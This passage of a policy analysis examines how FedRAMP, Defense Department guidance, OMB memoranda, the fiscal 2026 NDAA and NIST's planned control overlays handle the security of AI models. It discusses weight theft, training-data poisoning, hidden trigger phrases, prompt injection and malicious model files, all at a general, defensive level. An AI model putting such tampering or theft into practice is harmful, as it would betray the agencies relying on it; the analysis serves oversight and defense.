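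In May 2025 FedRAMP proposed making its review depend on how an agency uses a service. Its draft guidance on scope excludes a public chatbot when staff enter only public or non-sensitive information, for instance to troubleshoot a video conferencing system, but covers a service that searches an agency's internal documents. Each agency decides for itself whether FedRAMP applies. When it decides that FedRAMP doesn't apply, its own judgment is the only review, and nobody has assessed even the platform on the government's behalf.

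#### The five criteria of August 2025

FedRAMP returned to fast-tracking that summer. The council of federal chief information officers wrote to the FedRAMP Board on August 12, 2025, urgently asking it to prioritize chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. GSA (2025) announced the new policy later that month and promised to cut authorization from months to a few weeks. To qualify, a service has to meet all five criteria that FedRAMP (2025) set:

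- It has the features that large organizations expect, including single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of user accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected. If the provider trains a model on a customer's data, what the model learns may not leave that customer's environment without permission.
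- At least five large federal agencies want it, or the council of chief information officers has recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's government-wide purchasing program.
- It can meet the requirements of a 20x authorization within two months.

The data criterion comes closest to covering the model, because it limits where a customized version of the weights can go. But it is meant to protect the customer's data, and it places no condition on the company's original weights.

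None of the five criteria covers where those weights came from, whether anyone has checked them for tampering, how the developer protects its other copies, or how the model responds to hostile prompts. FedRAMP does not ask for a model card either, so the 2025 criteria require less information about the model than the 2024 framework did. The entry for ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the list, addresses each criterion but does not name a model.

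These are rules for joining a queue, so a defender of the view would not expect them to test anything. In GSA's announcement, however, deputy commissioner Thomas Shedd said agencies would get technologies "vetted using FedRAMP's security standards." The statement is accurate, but a busy official could take it to mean that someone has vetted the AI. If agencies are responsible for assessing the model, they need to know that FedRAMP has left that to them.

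### Assess Only in the Defense Department

The Defense Department (DoD) describes a similar division of labor in version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, dated July 14 (DoD, 2025). It splits an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer, which supplies computing power, storage and security monitoring, needs an authorization to operate (ATO), but the department says that "AI models do not need an ATO".

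A model goes through the Assess Only process instead. Suppose a logistics unit wants to add a model to a planning system that it runs in an approved cloud. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The unit's team gathers evidence on the model. DoD asks for its source, its training background, the results of scans and the results of cybersecurity tests, along with purchase records, a history of changes and, where applicable, a list of software components.
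2. The team adds this evidence to the authorization package of the system that will host the model, with a recommendation on how sensitive the model is.
3. A security control assessor reviews the package.
4. The system's authorizing official decides whether to accept the risk of the whole system, including the model, and signs or refuses the ATO. Nobody signs a separate approval for the model.

If a scan finds a serious flaw that the team cannot fix, the official can refuse to authorize the system. The official can also authorize it with a written justification and a plan for tracking the remaining risk.

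The unit may later want to replace the model with a newer one. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization", but the team still has to run code and vulnerability scans and check that the new model brings no unacceptable risk. If the model changes the system's overall risk, the system should get a new authorization, and the authorizing official makes the final decision. Under FedRAMP's procedure for changes, by contrast, the provider makes the initial assessment of how significant a new model is.

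Assess Only goes further than anything in FedRAMP in treating the model as a separate item that needs its own evidence, which a government official who knows the mission sees before signing. DoD also explicitly calls for "software and model integrity checks", whereas FedRAMP lets each provider decide which files to check.

How much evidence is enough is another matter. DoD's own rules require the assessment, but the guide itself consists of advice and best practices, and system owners choose which of its controls are appropriate and feasible. The department acknowledges that it has no single answer to what counts as sufficient. It does not apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, although it expects organizations to use it in their annual reviews. It also says that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, even though performance figures should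 inform their decisions. A careful official can demand a thick file on a model, and a hurried one can accept a few pages. (Congress has since ordered the department to set up a central team for assessing models, which could make practice more uniform.)

### Theft, poisoning and hostile input in the guide

An appendix to the guide matches threats from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue to security controls at each stage of a system's life. For each control, it shows whether the priority applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The table lists the entries closest to the three kinds of model-level compromise.

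| Compromise | Threats in the appendix | Main controls for the model before deployment | Main controls for the model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integrity | A compromised supplier; poisoned training data; changes to the learning process or the model | Provenance (SR-4), validation as genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)), tamper detection (SR-9), integrity checking (SI-7) | Configuration control and monitoring |
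| Weight theft | Unauthorized access to the model; extraction and replication of the model; theft of intellectual property | Access limits, encryption at rest (SC-28), hidden markers (SI-20) | Access limits, hidden markers (SI-20) |
| Adversarial robustness | Evasion, injection attacks, floods of junk data | Penetration testing (CA-8), developer testing (SA-11) | Input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15), vulnerability scanning (RA-5) |

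On paper, this list suits models better than any FedRAMP baseline because it includes SR-4, SR-4(3) and SI-20, which every FedRAMP baseline leaves out.

The department also warns that, through poisoning, an attacker can embed a vulnerability that "may not be easily detectable" and trigger it later with a chosen input. Its main remedy is to secure the training environment and monitor training as it happens.

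That remedy suits a model that the department trains itself. When a company trains the model, the company controls the training environment and most of the development phase. The appendix lists integrity checking and penetration testing under development but not among its priorities for a deployed system. DoD does not present the appendix as complete, and the hosting system will have its own integrity checks and penetration tests under the department's general rules. But a team that follows the appendix closely could assume that the developer had already done these checks and tests on the model.

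The guidance on theft has a similar problem. The appendix mostly concerns attacks on the system the department operates, such as querying a model many times and training an imitation on its answers, which copies the model's behavior without access to the weights file. Elsewhere in the guide, DoD tells its organizations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that uses the AI system. Read literally, this would cover a company's training cluster and its checkpoints, but the guide does not explain how a single unit would inspect them.

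### A closed commercial model

Whether an agency can do this assessment depends heavily on the kind of model it buys. If a developer publishes the weights, the agency can download them, compare the file's hash with the published one, scan the file for malicious code and test the model for as long as it likes. With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, the weights stay with the vendor or its cloud provider, and the agency sends questions to a service and reads the answers.

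In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out what agencies must request when they buy a language model. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, is about political neutrality and factual accuracy, not security, but it is the clearest guide to what a civilian buyer can expect to receive. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, one or more cards describing the model, the system or the data, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback.

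The four kinds of evidence that DoD wants on a model can be compared with this minimum.

An agency can usually establish the model's **source** easily when it buys from the developer. The source can be less clear when the agency buys through a reseller or another software company. OMB notes that these vendors may know less about the model, and that what they can provide depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. Even buying directly doesn't confirm that the deployed file is the one the developer meant to release.

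The agency gets whatever summary of the **training background** the developer put in its card. If the agency wants more, OMB suggests asking about training done outside the United States and changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Both could matter for security, although OMB's reason for including them is neutrality. These questions are optional, and the agency has no direct way to check the answers.

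OMB's minimum does not include scan results. A vendor could give the agency a scan of the software that runs the model, as it would for any cloud product, but the agency cannot scan the model's weights without access to the file.

**Test results** are the most promising of the four, because cards often contain evaluation scores. Some cards also cover attacks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported tests of how the model responded to malicious instructions hidden in what it read. But the developer picks the tests, and the agency's version may have different filters, instructions and connections to other software from the version tested. An agency can fill part of this gap by running its own attacks on the service, with the vendor's permission.

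OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requirements that would force a vendor to disclose its weights. This makes independent inspection harder, but it is sensible protection against theft, since every agency with a copy would be another place to steal the weights from. An agency could instead ask the vendor to let an independent assessor compare hashes of the weights, which would expose the alteration in the earlier example without revealing the weights themselves. M-26-04 neither prohibits nor suggests such a request.

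This view is harder to apply to the closed services that FedRAMP certifies than to open models. An agency can assess a model most thoroughly when it downloads the model and runs it itself, but FedRAMP does not cover models used that way. With a certified closed service, the agency can see the model's answers but depends on the vendor for nearly all other information about it.

### What civilian agencies have to test

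OMB's main rule on testing AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. When the output is a principal basis for an agency's decision, OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefits fraud and screening job applicants.

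For high-impact uses, an agency has to plan and run tests that reflect the conditions it expects in the real world. If the agency has no access to the model, OMB requires it to test another way, such as querying the service and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The agency also has to write an impact assessment, have someone outside the project review it, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. After deployment, it must monitor the AI for harm to its performance and security. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices. If a use does not comply, the agency has to stop using the AI for it.

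Together, these duties are the best evidence for the view. They make the agency responsible for the assessment, tie it to a specific use, and provide a workable way to assess a model whose internals the agency cannot inspect. The benefits office in the earlier example would have to test its model on realistic claims before relying on it.

It isn't clear that the agency would have to test the model against an attacker. OMB lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation of AI" among the things that can create risk, and a careful agency would take that as a reason to try hostile inputs. But the testing requirement doesn't mention them, and an agency could read it as a requirement to measure accuracy. M-25-21 also doesn't ask for proof that the weights are genuine or that the developer keeps them safe. Querying the service would be a poor way to check either, because ordinary tests would probably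 miss a rare trigger phrase and a stolen model gives the same answers as it did before the theft.

Many uses fall outside the duty. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Small pilot projects are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The largest exclusion is probably ordinary office work. FedRAMP fast-tracks chatbots for "routine and repeated use by federal workers", and using one to summarize a meeting or draft a memo is not making a high-impact decision. An attack like the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot could still expose sensitive data from this kind of work.

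An agency's label for a use can therefore determine whether anyone tests the model. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM, the government's personnel office, issued a memo in August 2026 advising that using AI to support the evaluation of applicants probably does not fall into the category that needs more risk management. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The two positions are compatible if a human really makes the decision and the AI only helps. But a recruiter with 900 applications may rely on the AI's assessment more than the label suggests.

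OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22. The summary in the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) lists tracking AI performance and managing risk as one of the memorandum's three themes. Citing M-25-22, M-26-04 advises agencies to consider requiring new disclosures from a vendor that adds AI features or components to a product already under contract. Such disclosures would help an agency whose vendor changes models in the middle of a contract, but agencies are not obliged to require them. OMB's list of memoranda as of July 9, 2026 shows no replacement for either M-25-21 or M-25-22.

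### Two signatures, and little public evidence

Even where testing is mandatory, responsibility for the model can end up with neither of the two officials involved. OMB keeps the acceptance of AI risk separate from the authorization of information systems. The official who signs the ATO reads a security package that may not cover the model, while the official who accepts the AI risk reads an impact assessment about benefits, fairness and outcomes. Each might reasonably assume that the other has asked where the weights came from. OMB advises agencies to update their authorization processes for AI where necessary, and they could assign this question to someone when they do.

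Under M-25-21, agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. Most also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, although the Defense Department does not have to list individual ones. These records can show which uses an agency considers risky and which safeguards it has waived, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish their tests. Without the tests, or an audit by an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, an outsider cannot tell whether an agency tried to attack its model or only checked that the answers were usually right.

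Having each agency assess the model can also duplicate work. The case for assessing a cloud only once also applies to facts about a model that do not change from one agency to another. If 40 agencies use the same model, all 40 need to know whether anyone tampered with it, and the answer is the same for all of them. The Defense Department's solution is reciprocity, under which one unit shares its evidence and another decides whether it suits a new mission. The department warns that this fails if units do not share their results. Reciprocity also cannot supply evidence that the first unit never got from the vendor.

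An agency has the best chance of getting that evidence before it signs a contract. OMB allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing offers, as long as the solicitation says so. A buyer could therefore favor a vendor that provides the results of hostile-input tests or lets an assessor compare hashes. If a small agency asks for this on its own, the vendor may prefer to lose the sale, but a very large customer could require it in all its contracts.

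## The view that defense contracts should set security rules for models

Reformers want defense contracts to place security duties on whoever develops, stores or hosts a model for the military. They argue that this is necessary because a review of the hosting cloud begins only after the developer has trained, stored and copied the model. By then an intruder may have stolen the weights, poisoned the training data or tampered with the finished model. The Defense Department is one of the few customers large enough to put such duties into every contract.

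A defense contract can cover systems that a FedRAMP certification may miss. FedRAMP certifies a service, and the cluster used to train a model may fall outside the scope of the assessment. Because a contract binds the company, it can require the company to encrypt its checkpoints, record a hash of the weights when training ends, and tell the Defense Department about a break-in. A company that breaks these promises can lose the contract. If it knowingly bills the government while lying about its security, it may also face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

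Congress accepted much of this argument in December 2025, when it enacted the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defense policy law. ARI, an advocacy group that had lobbied for section 1513 of the act, wrote in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section "closes a dangerous gap in how military AI systems are protected." Part of ARI's argument is that if the Pentagon sets security requirements for what it buys, vendors have a commercial reason to build in protection against model theft and poisoned training data. In *CMMC for AI*, a law firm's alert to contractors, Ferraro called section 1513 "an important first".

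### What Congress ordered

Three sections of the act bear directly on models. Only section 1513 leads to duties for companies.

| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 | Section 1533 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A department-wide policy on AI security | A security framework for AI that the department acquires, followed by contract rules | A team and a standard method for assessing models |
| Threats named | Tampering, supply chain attacks, model extraction, prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, malicious model files | Insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, exposure or theft | None by name |
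| Whom it binds | The department | The department, then its AI contractors | The department |
| Deadlines | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 | Progress update by June 16, 2026; no date for the framework or the contract rules | Team by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
| Room for weighing cost | None stated | The department must weigh costs, including slower AI development | None stated, though the level of assessment depends on the risk of the use |

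#### A policy and a report

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists many of the threats that a cloud review can miss. One is "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides a program inside a model file so that it runs when a user loads the file. Another is model extraction through repeated queries. The list does not expressly mention theft of the weights file, although the policy could treat that as a supply chain attack or a data leak.

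The policy has to cover the whole life cycle of a system and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It could therefore turn some of the advice in the department's guide to Assess Only into requirements. This would affect a company only indirectly, when a military unit asked it for more evidence.

The report may matter more to outsiders, because a candid one would show whether the department thinks its cloud reviews leave the model unprotected. Congress told the department to identify gaps in its existing security measures "related to threats specific to the use of artificial intelligence and machine learning." The report must also cover unauthorized AI software in use at the department and any further legal powers the department needs.

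(Readers who look these provisions up should use the text of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but Congress put both in section 1513.)

#### A framework that becomes contract terms

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. The department must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for defense contracts, or take "other similar action" to make contractors follow those practices. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts.

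The department has to build on existing frameworks as far as feasible. Congress named NIST's SP 800 series, which contains the control catalogue and may soon include NIST's planned AI overlays. It also named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's program for checking how contractors protect sensitive information on their own computers.

Section 1513's requirements must rise with the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause. RAND, a research organization, similarly grades defenses for model weights by the attackers they can stop. Contractors working on the most capable systems would need protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". A cloud service that is a national security system needs at least IL5. Section 1513 would apply a comparable standard to a contractor's work on a model, which no impact level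 clearly covers.

The department has wide discretion in weighing the drawbacks of security rules. It must consider their effect on the country's technological leadership and weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the security benefits. Those considerations could justify rejecting an expensive requirement, such as moving every checkpoint into a facility built for classified work, but they are a poor reason to reject comparing two hashes, which takes a computer very little time.

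Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that the department will weigh the two sides evenly. They cite an AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." They urge Congress to press the department on whether it takes threats such as tampering seriously in its cost-benefit analysis.

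Another provision, section 6601, requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The guidance does not bind companies by itself, but the department could copy parts of it into the contract rules.

#### A team to assess models

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a team drawn from across the military, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to produce a single framework for assessing the models the department uses. The framework must include performance standards, requirements for documenting how a developer built a model, and testing procedures. Individual units currently work out much of this themselves.

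Congress listed FedRAMP as one of the security and compliance requirements in this framework, alongside the testing procedures and the documentation. This is fairly good evidence that Congress did not regard FedRAMP certification as an assessment of the model. If it had, the framework would have needed little more on security than a rule to buy certified services.

The team must also write procedures for accepting civilian agencies' assessments. If the Department of Energy had already tested a model thoroughly, the military could reuse the results instead of starting again. This would extend the Defense Department's reciprocity among its own units to civilian agencies.

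The duty to carry out assessments covers only "major" systems. A system qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the department rates high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or a business function such as personnel management.

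Systems used only for research and testing are exempt. A department-wide chatbot tied to an important enough system would easily qualify, but a model that helps 40 planners choose targets would not, however serious the consequences of a planted behavior. Basumallik and colleagues criticize this threshold because the most powerful systems may have few users. They also say that key terms are undefined and that the schedule is slow, since developers will release many new models before the first assessments are due in January 2028.

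### Whether section 1513 reaches the developer's own sites

FedRAMP's scope rule doesn't make clear whether a developer's training cluster is covered. Section 1513 is broader, covering an AI system the department has acquired "and all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle of such system". Congress's examples include source code, model weights, details of the training methods, and the data used in development.

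Much of what is on that list stays with the developer. A company that sells access to a chatbot doesn't deliver its training data or source code, so a rule that covered only the delivered service could hardly protect them. Congress also told the department to adjust its requirements to the separate tasks of development, deployment, storage and hosting. The most natural reading is that the rules can cover the places where the company trained the model and keeps copies of it.

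A developer could still argue that its duties cover the service it sells to the military but not the cluster where it trained the model. The law binds an entity that has an agreement with the department "under which" it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. A company that trained its model for the public and later sold the military a subscription did not do the training under that agreement. The developer could add that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and that the theft of a copy elsewhere does not change the military's own copy.

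The department has a reasonable answer to both points. Deployment alone makes the company a covered entity, and it must then protect technology that includes the weights and the development materials. The law also ties the strength of the requirements to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of theft, and those risks are much the same whichever copy a thief takes.

How far the rules reach therefore depends partly on how the department gets the model.

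| Arrangement | Whom section 1513 binds | The original developer's training and storage sites |
|---|---|---|
| A developer builds a model under a defense contract | The developer | Covered |
| A developer sells access to its existing commercial model | The developer | Probably covered, though the developer has an argument against it |
| A cloud or software company sells a service that runs someone else's model | The seller | Covered only if the developer has its own agreement, or if the contract rules make the seller pass the duties on |
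| A military unit downloads a published model | Any contractor that stores, hosts or deploys it | Not covered if the developer has no agreement with the department |

The third arrangement is common, and under it the firm that trained the model may have no agreement with the department. Defense contract rules often require a contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, but section 1513 doesn't mention subcontractors. Unless the new rules cover them, the company that trained the model could be exempt, and the reseller would be making promises about weights it has never held.

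The definition also excludes models that the department hasn't acquired. A developer may keep a stronger, unreleased model on the same cluster as the one it sells to the military. Securing the cluster would protect both models, but the law gives the department no direct authority over the unreleased one.

### What has happened since the act passed

It is unclear whether the department met either deadline in section 1512. Congress didn't require it to publish the policy, and the report on gaps goes to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. An agency or vendor that wants the report's findings may have to ask the committees or the department.

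The progress update on section 1513 was also due only to Congress. Basumallik and colleagues, who reviewed the act's AI provisions in July 2026, still listed the framework as something to watch for the rest of the year. They suggested that experts look for requests for public comment, since the law requires the department to seek out industry and academia. The department also owed Congress a briefing on the assessment team within 30 days of forming it. Little of this work is visible to the public. For example, the deadline for creating a similar body, a steering committee on advanced AI, was April 1, but at the end of June no public document indicated whether it existed.

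Meanwhile, the administration has pressed for faster buying. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". According to Basumallik and colleagues, it isn't clear how this fits with the slower work of the assessment team. Congress has also added to the time pressure through another section of the same act, which sets mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services.

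#### The suspension of CMMC's second phase

CMMC was the obvious way to implement section 1513 because it already checks security inside contractors' companies. Contractors assess themselves in its first phase. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have added more outside assessments.

The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, suspended it on July 13, 2026. The department's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification by an outside assessor can cost a small firm about $593,800. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and government-led certification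 from solicitations and existing contracts.

A DFARS clause still requires contractors to safeguard the department's sensitive information. Contractors assess themselves against a NIST standard, SP 800-171, and the government checks some of them.

The announcement doesn't mention AI, and Section 1513 remains in force because the department cannot cancel an act of Congress by pausing a program. Congress named CMMC as one framework to extend, and only as far as feasible, so the department can still put AI requirements directly into contracts.

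The suspension puts verification at risk. If the AI rules took effect during it, a developer might have to certify its own handling of the weights, with only an occasional government check. The False Claims Act gives the company a reason to be truthful, but even an honest company can misjudge its own defenses. The reformers' case depends on outsiders being able to inspect the developer, and under self-assessment that happens only when the government chooses to do it.

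CMMC would have needed changes to cover AI models in any case. It protects government information that contractors hold, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The weights of a commercial model are normally the company's own property, made with its own money and data, so a contractor could pass a CMMC assessment without showing the assessor where it keeps them. Extending the program to AI would mean covering a new kind of asset as well as new threats.

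The cost argument is also weaker for the largest AI developers than for the machine shops and small software firms that make up much of the defense supply chain, because a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford an assessor. But a small company that adapts a published model for the Navy may find an assessor as hard to afford as a machine shop does, and a single rule for every AI contractor would revive the complaint that led to the suspension. Section 1513's instruction to tailor requirements to each contractor's tasks gives the department a way to avoid that problem.

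The future of CMMC is undecided. By early September the department was working through more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted a more dynamic program that focused less on assessments at a single point in time. That would suit models, which change often. But Arrington (2026), who previously held Davies' job, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. In late October the task force reviewing the program outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

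### What the fiscal 2027 bill would change

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the next defense act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The details below come from a House subcommittee's May text (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*), and later versions may differ. Section numbers restart each year, so sections 1512 and 1513 of this bill are unrelated to the earlier sections with those numbers.

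The most relevant proposal is a "rapid deployment framework" that aims to make new AI systems available within 30 days of public release on platforms that serve many parts of the department. It would include adversarial testing and an assessment of supply chain risks. The department would also keep a registry of each system's version history and security status. Military users could then look up which version was running and whether anyone had tested it, information the FedRAMP Marketplace doesn't show.

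Thirty days is a short time for all that. FedRAMP's warning period for a transformative change alone is 30 business days, or about six weeks. To meet the House's target on a FedRAMP-certified service, the provider would have to give its warning before the public release, or classify the model as a smaller change and tell agencies afterward. Testers would have less than the full 30 days, because engineers would need part of that time to connect the model to the department's systems.

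The bill directs the department to maintain security by integrating the rapid process with the policy and framework from the fiscal 2026 act. Section 1513 therefore remains a condition of using the rapid process. But if the department has not finished the framework when that process begins, there will be a deadline for deployment and no agreed list of what a developer must do first.

A separate proposal would create a central program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A "vulnerability" would include any exploitable weakness that could compromise a system's integrity or cause unauthorized behavior. That definition would cover a planted trigger phrase or a model's tendency to follow instructions in incoming email. The department could not retaliate against contractors or subcontractors at any tier solely for reporting a problem in good faith.

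Weight theft fits the bill's definition of an incident less well. The definition covers events in which an AI system causes harm, operates outside its approved limits, performs much worse than it should, or comes close to causing serious harm. Copying model weights from a developer's storage involves none of these, so the theft itself would not clearly be an incident, though the weakness that let the thief in might be reportable if it could also let someone alter the model.

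### When the department distrusts the vendor

The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which supplies AI models, as a supply-chain risk in 2026, without waiting for these rules. The designation lets the department keep a company's products out of its purchases.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

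On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its challenge to the designation (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

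The majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic could do to Claude, which didn't depend on finding that anyone had altered the weights or that Claude had failed a test. Better evidence about the model would not have met the government's objection, because its concern was what Anthropic might choose to ship next. A hash comparison, for example, can show that the weights are the ones Anthropic intended to ship, but not what it will ship later.

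This problem differs from a failure of model integrity. A designation protects the department only if the department has judged the developer correctly. It would exclude a sound model from a company the department distrusts, but would not stop a poisoned model from a company it trusts. Congress made a similar judgment in section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act, which bars the department from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from several countries, but allows case-by-case waivers.

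Like Anthropic, any company that runs a closed model as a service can replace the weights, change the model's instructions, or switch it off. If that ability is a security risk, the department faces it with every such vendor, including those it has no dispute with. Contract rules could limit the risk for all of them. The department could require its approval before any update, have an independent assessor compare hashes afterward, and insist on keeping a working copy that the vendor cannot change remotely. Section 1513 would allow such rules, since its framework must cover tampering and supply chain risks.

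## Proposed civilian standards for securing AI models

Contract rules under section 1513 would bind only companies that do business with the military. Reformers could also change the standards that FedRAMP and the Defense Department already use. Both take their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so civilian and military reviewers could apply a version adapted to AI without a new law. NIST has been working on such a version since 2025. Separately, the government has begun testing some of the most capable models before their release.

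### NIST's control overlays for AI

A control overlay adjusts the SP 800-53 controls for one kind of system. Its writers can select controls, reword them, add guidance, and fill in the blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organization. One such blank, in the integrity control SI-7, is the list of files to check. FedRAMP lets each provider write that list, and an overlay could add the model's weights to it.

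NIST named the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). In October 2026 it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to comply with the executive order on terminology. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, mentions weights, training data and configuration settings among the components that the overlays will address. It proposes five use cases:

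- adapting and using generative AI, such as an office assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants
- using a single AI agent, which can take actions with little supervision
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The first four overlays mainly concern organizations that use AI. A cloud provider could apply them to the copy of the weights that serves an agency. The developer overlay matters most for the weights because it would cover the company that creates them, where an intruder could alter or copy them before they reach a government cloud.

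For that overlay, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes matching SP 800-53 controls to the "critical-for-security model artifacts" in SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to developing generative AI securely. Assessors could then examine a training cluster with the same catalogue of controls they already use for the cloud. The overlay would give FedRAMP a list of controls to apply if it decided to assess training clusters, but would not itself bring them into FedRAMP's scope.

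### How an overlay rewrites a control

So far, NIST has published detailed text only for predictive AI. Its annotated outline, issued for a workshop on January 14, gives two example uses, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and screening résumés (NIST, 2026). The outline details 11 controls and lists several dozen more that the overlay may include.

One of the 11 is AC-6, least privilege, which in the catalogue requires an organization to give people, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. On an ordinary server, an assessor might check whether a payroll clerk can open medical files, or whether too many employees have administrator rights.

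The outline keeps that requirement and adds explanation and guidance. NIST notes that the moderate baseline already includes AC-6 and that the control applies throughout a model's life. It extends the explanation of the control to "users, services, models, and pipelines". A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains or updates a model. NIST says organizations should consider giving every training pipeline, every service that runs the model and every monitoring agent its own identity, and should restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also lists poisoning of the model and of its training data as the attacks the control should help prevent.

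An assessor with this text would know to check whether the account that runs the model can also overwrite its weights. An intruder who takes over the chatbot's server can change the model if that account has write access, but needs a second account if it can only read the weights.

However, the catalogue treats explanations as guidance, so a provider could ignore the advice on separate identities and still pass AC-6. NIST does not change the requirement's wording in any of the 11 worked examples. RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning, is the only one where NIST also fills in a blank in the requirement. It says organizations should scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. That would at least prompt a scan when a new model arrives, although scanners still look mainly for software flaws.

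The outline goes further than FedRAMP's baselines on a model's history. NIST proposes adding SR-4, the provenance control that no FedRAMP baseline includes, along with SI-7 and the authenticity control, SR-11. NIST assumes that developers will use the same threat modeling methods whether training happens inside the system's authorization boundary, in a separate group, or at an outside vendor, so buying a model is no reason to skip the analysis. NIST's list of controls omits SR-4(3), the check that a component is genuine and unaltered, but NIST describes it as incomplete.

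NIST's treatment of theft would need more work before it suited a frontier developer. One of the 11 controls, SC-7(10), is meant to stop information from leaving a system. NIST applies it to models in deployment and maintenance, and assumes that a leak may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may prevent it. NIST is mainly concerned that an attacker could extract training data or details of the model by using the application. That focus is reasonable for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, but a frontier developer's training cluster holds complete copies of weights that a foreign government might want to steal months before release.

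### What NIST has published, and what is late

In early December 2026, NIST's project page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, but no draft overlay.

NIST planned five reports, in this order:

1. IR 8605, an overview of the method
2. IR 8605A, on predictive AI
3. IR 8605B, on generative AI
4. IR 8605C, on controls for AI developers
5. IR 8605D, on single and multiple agents

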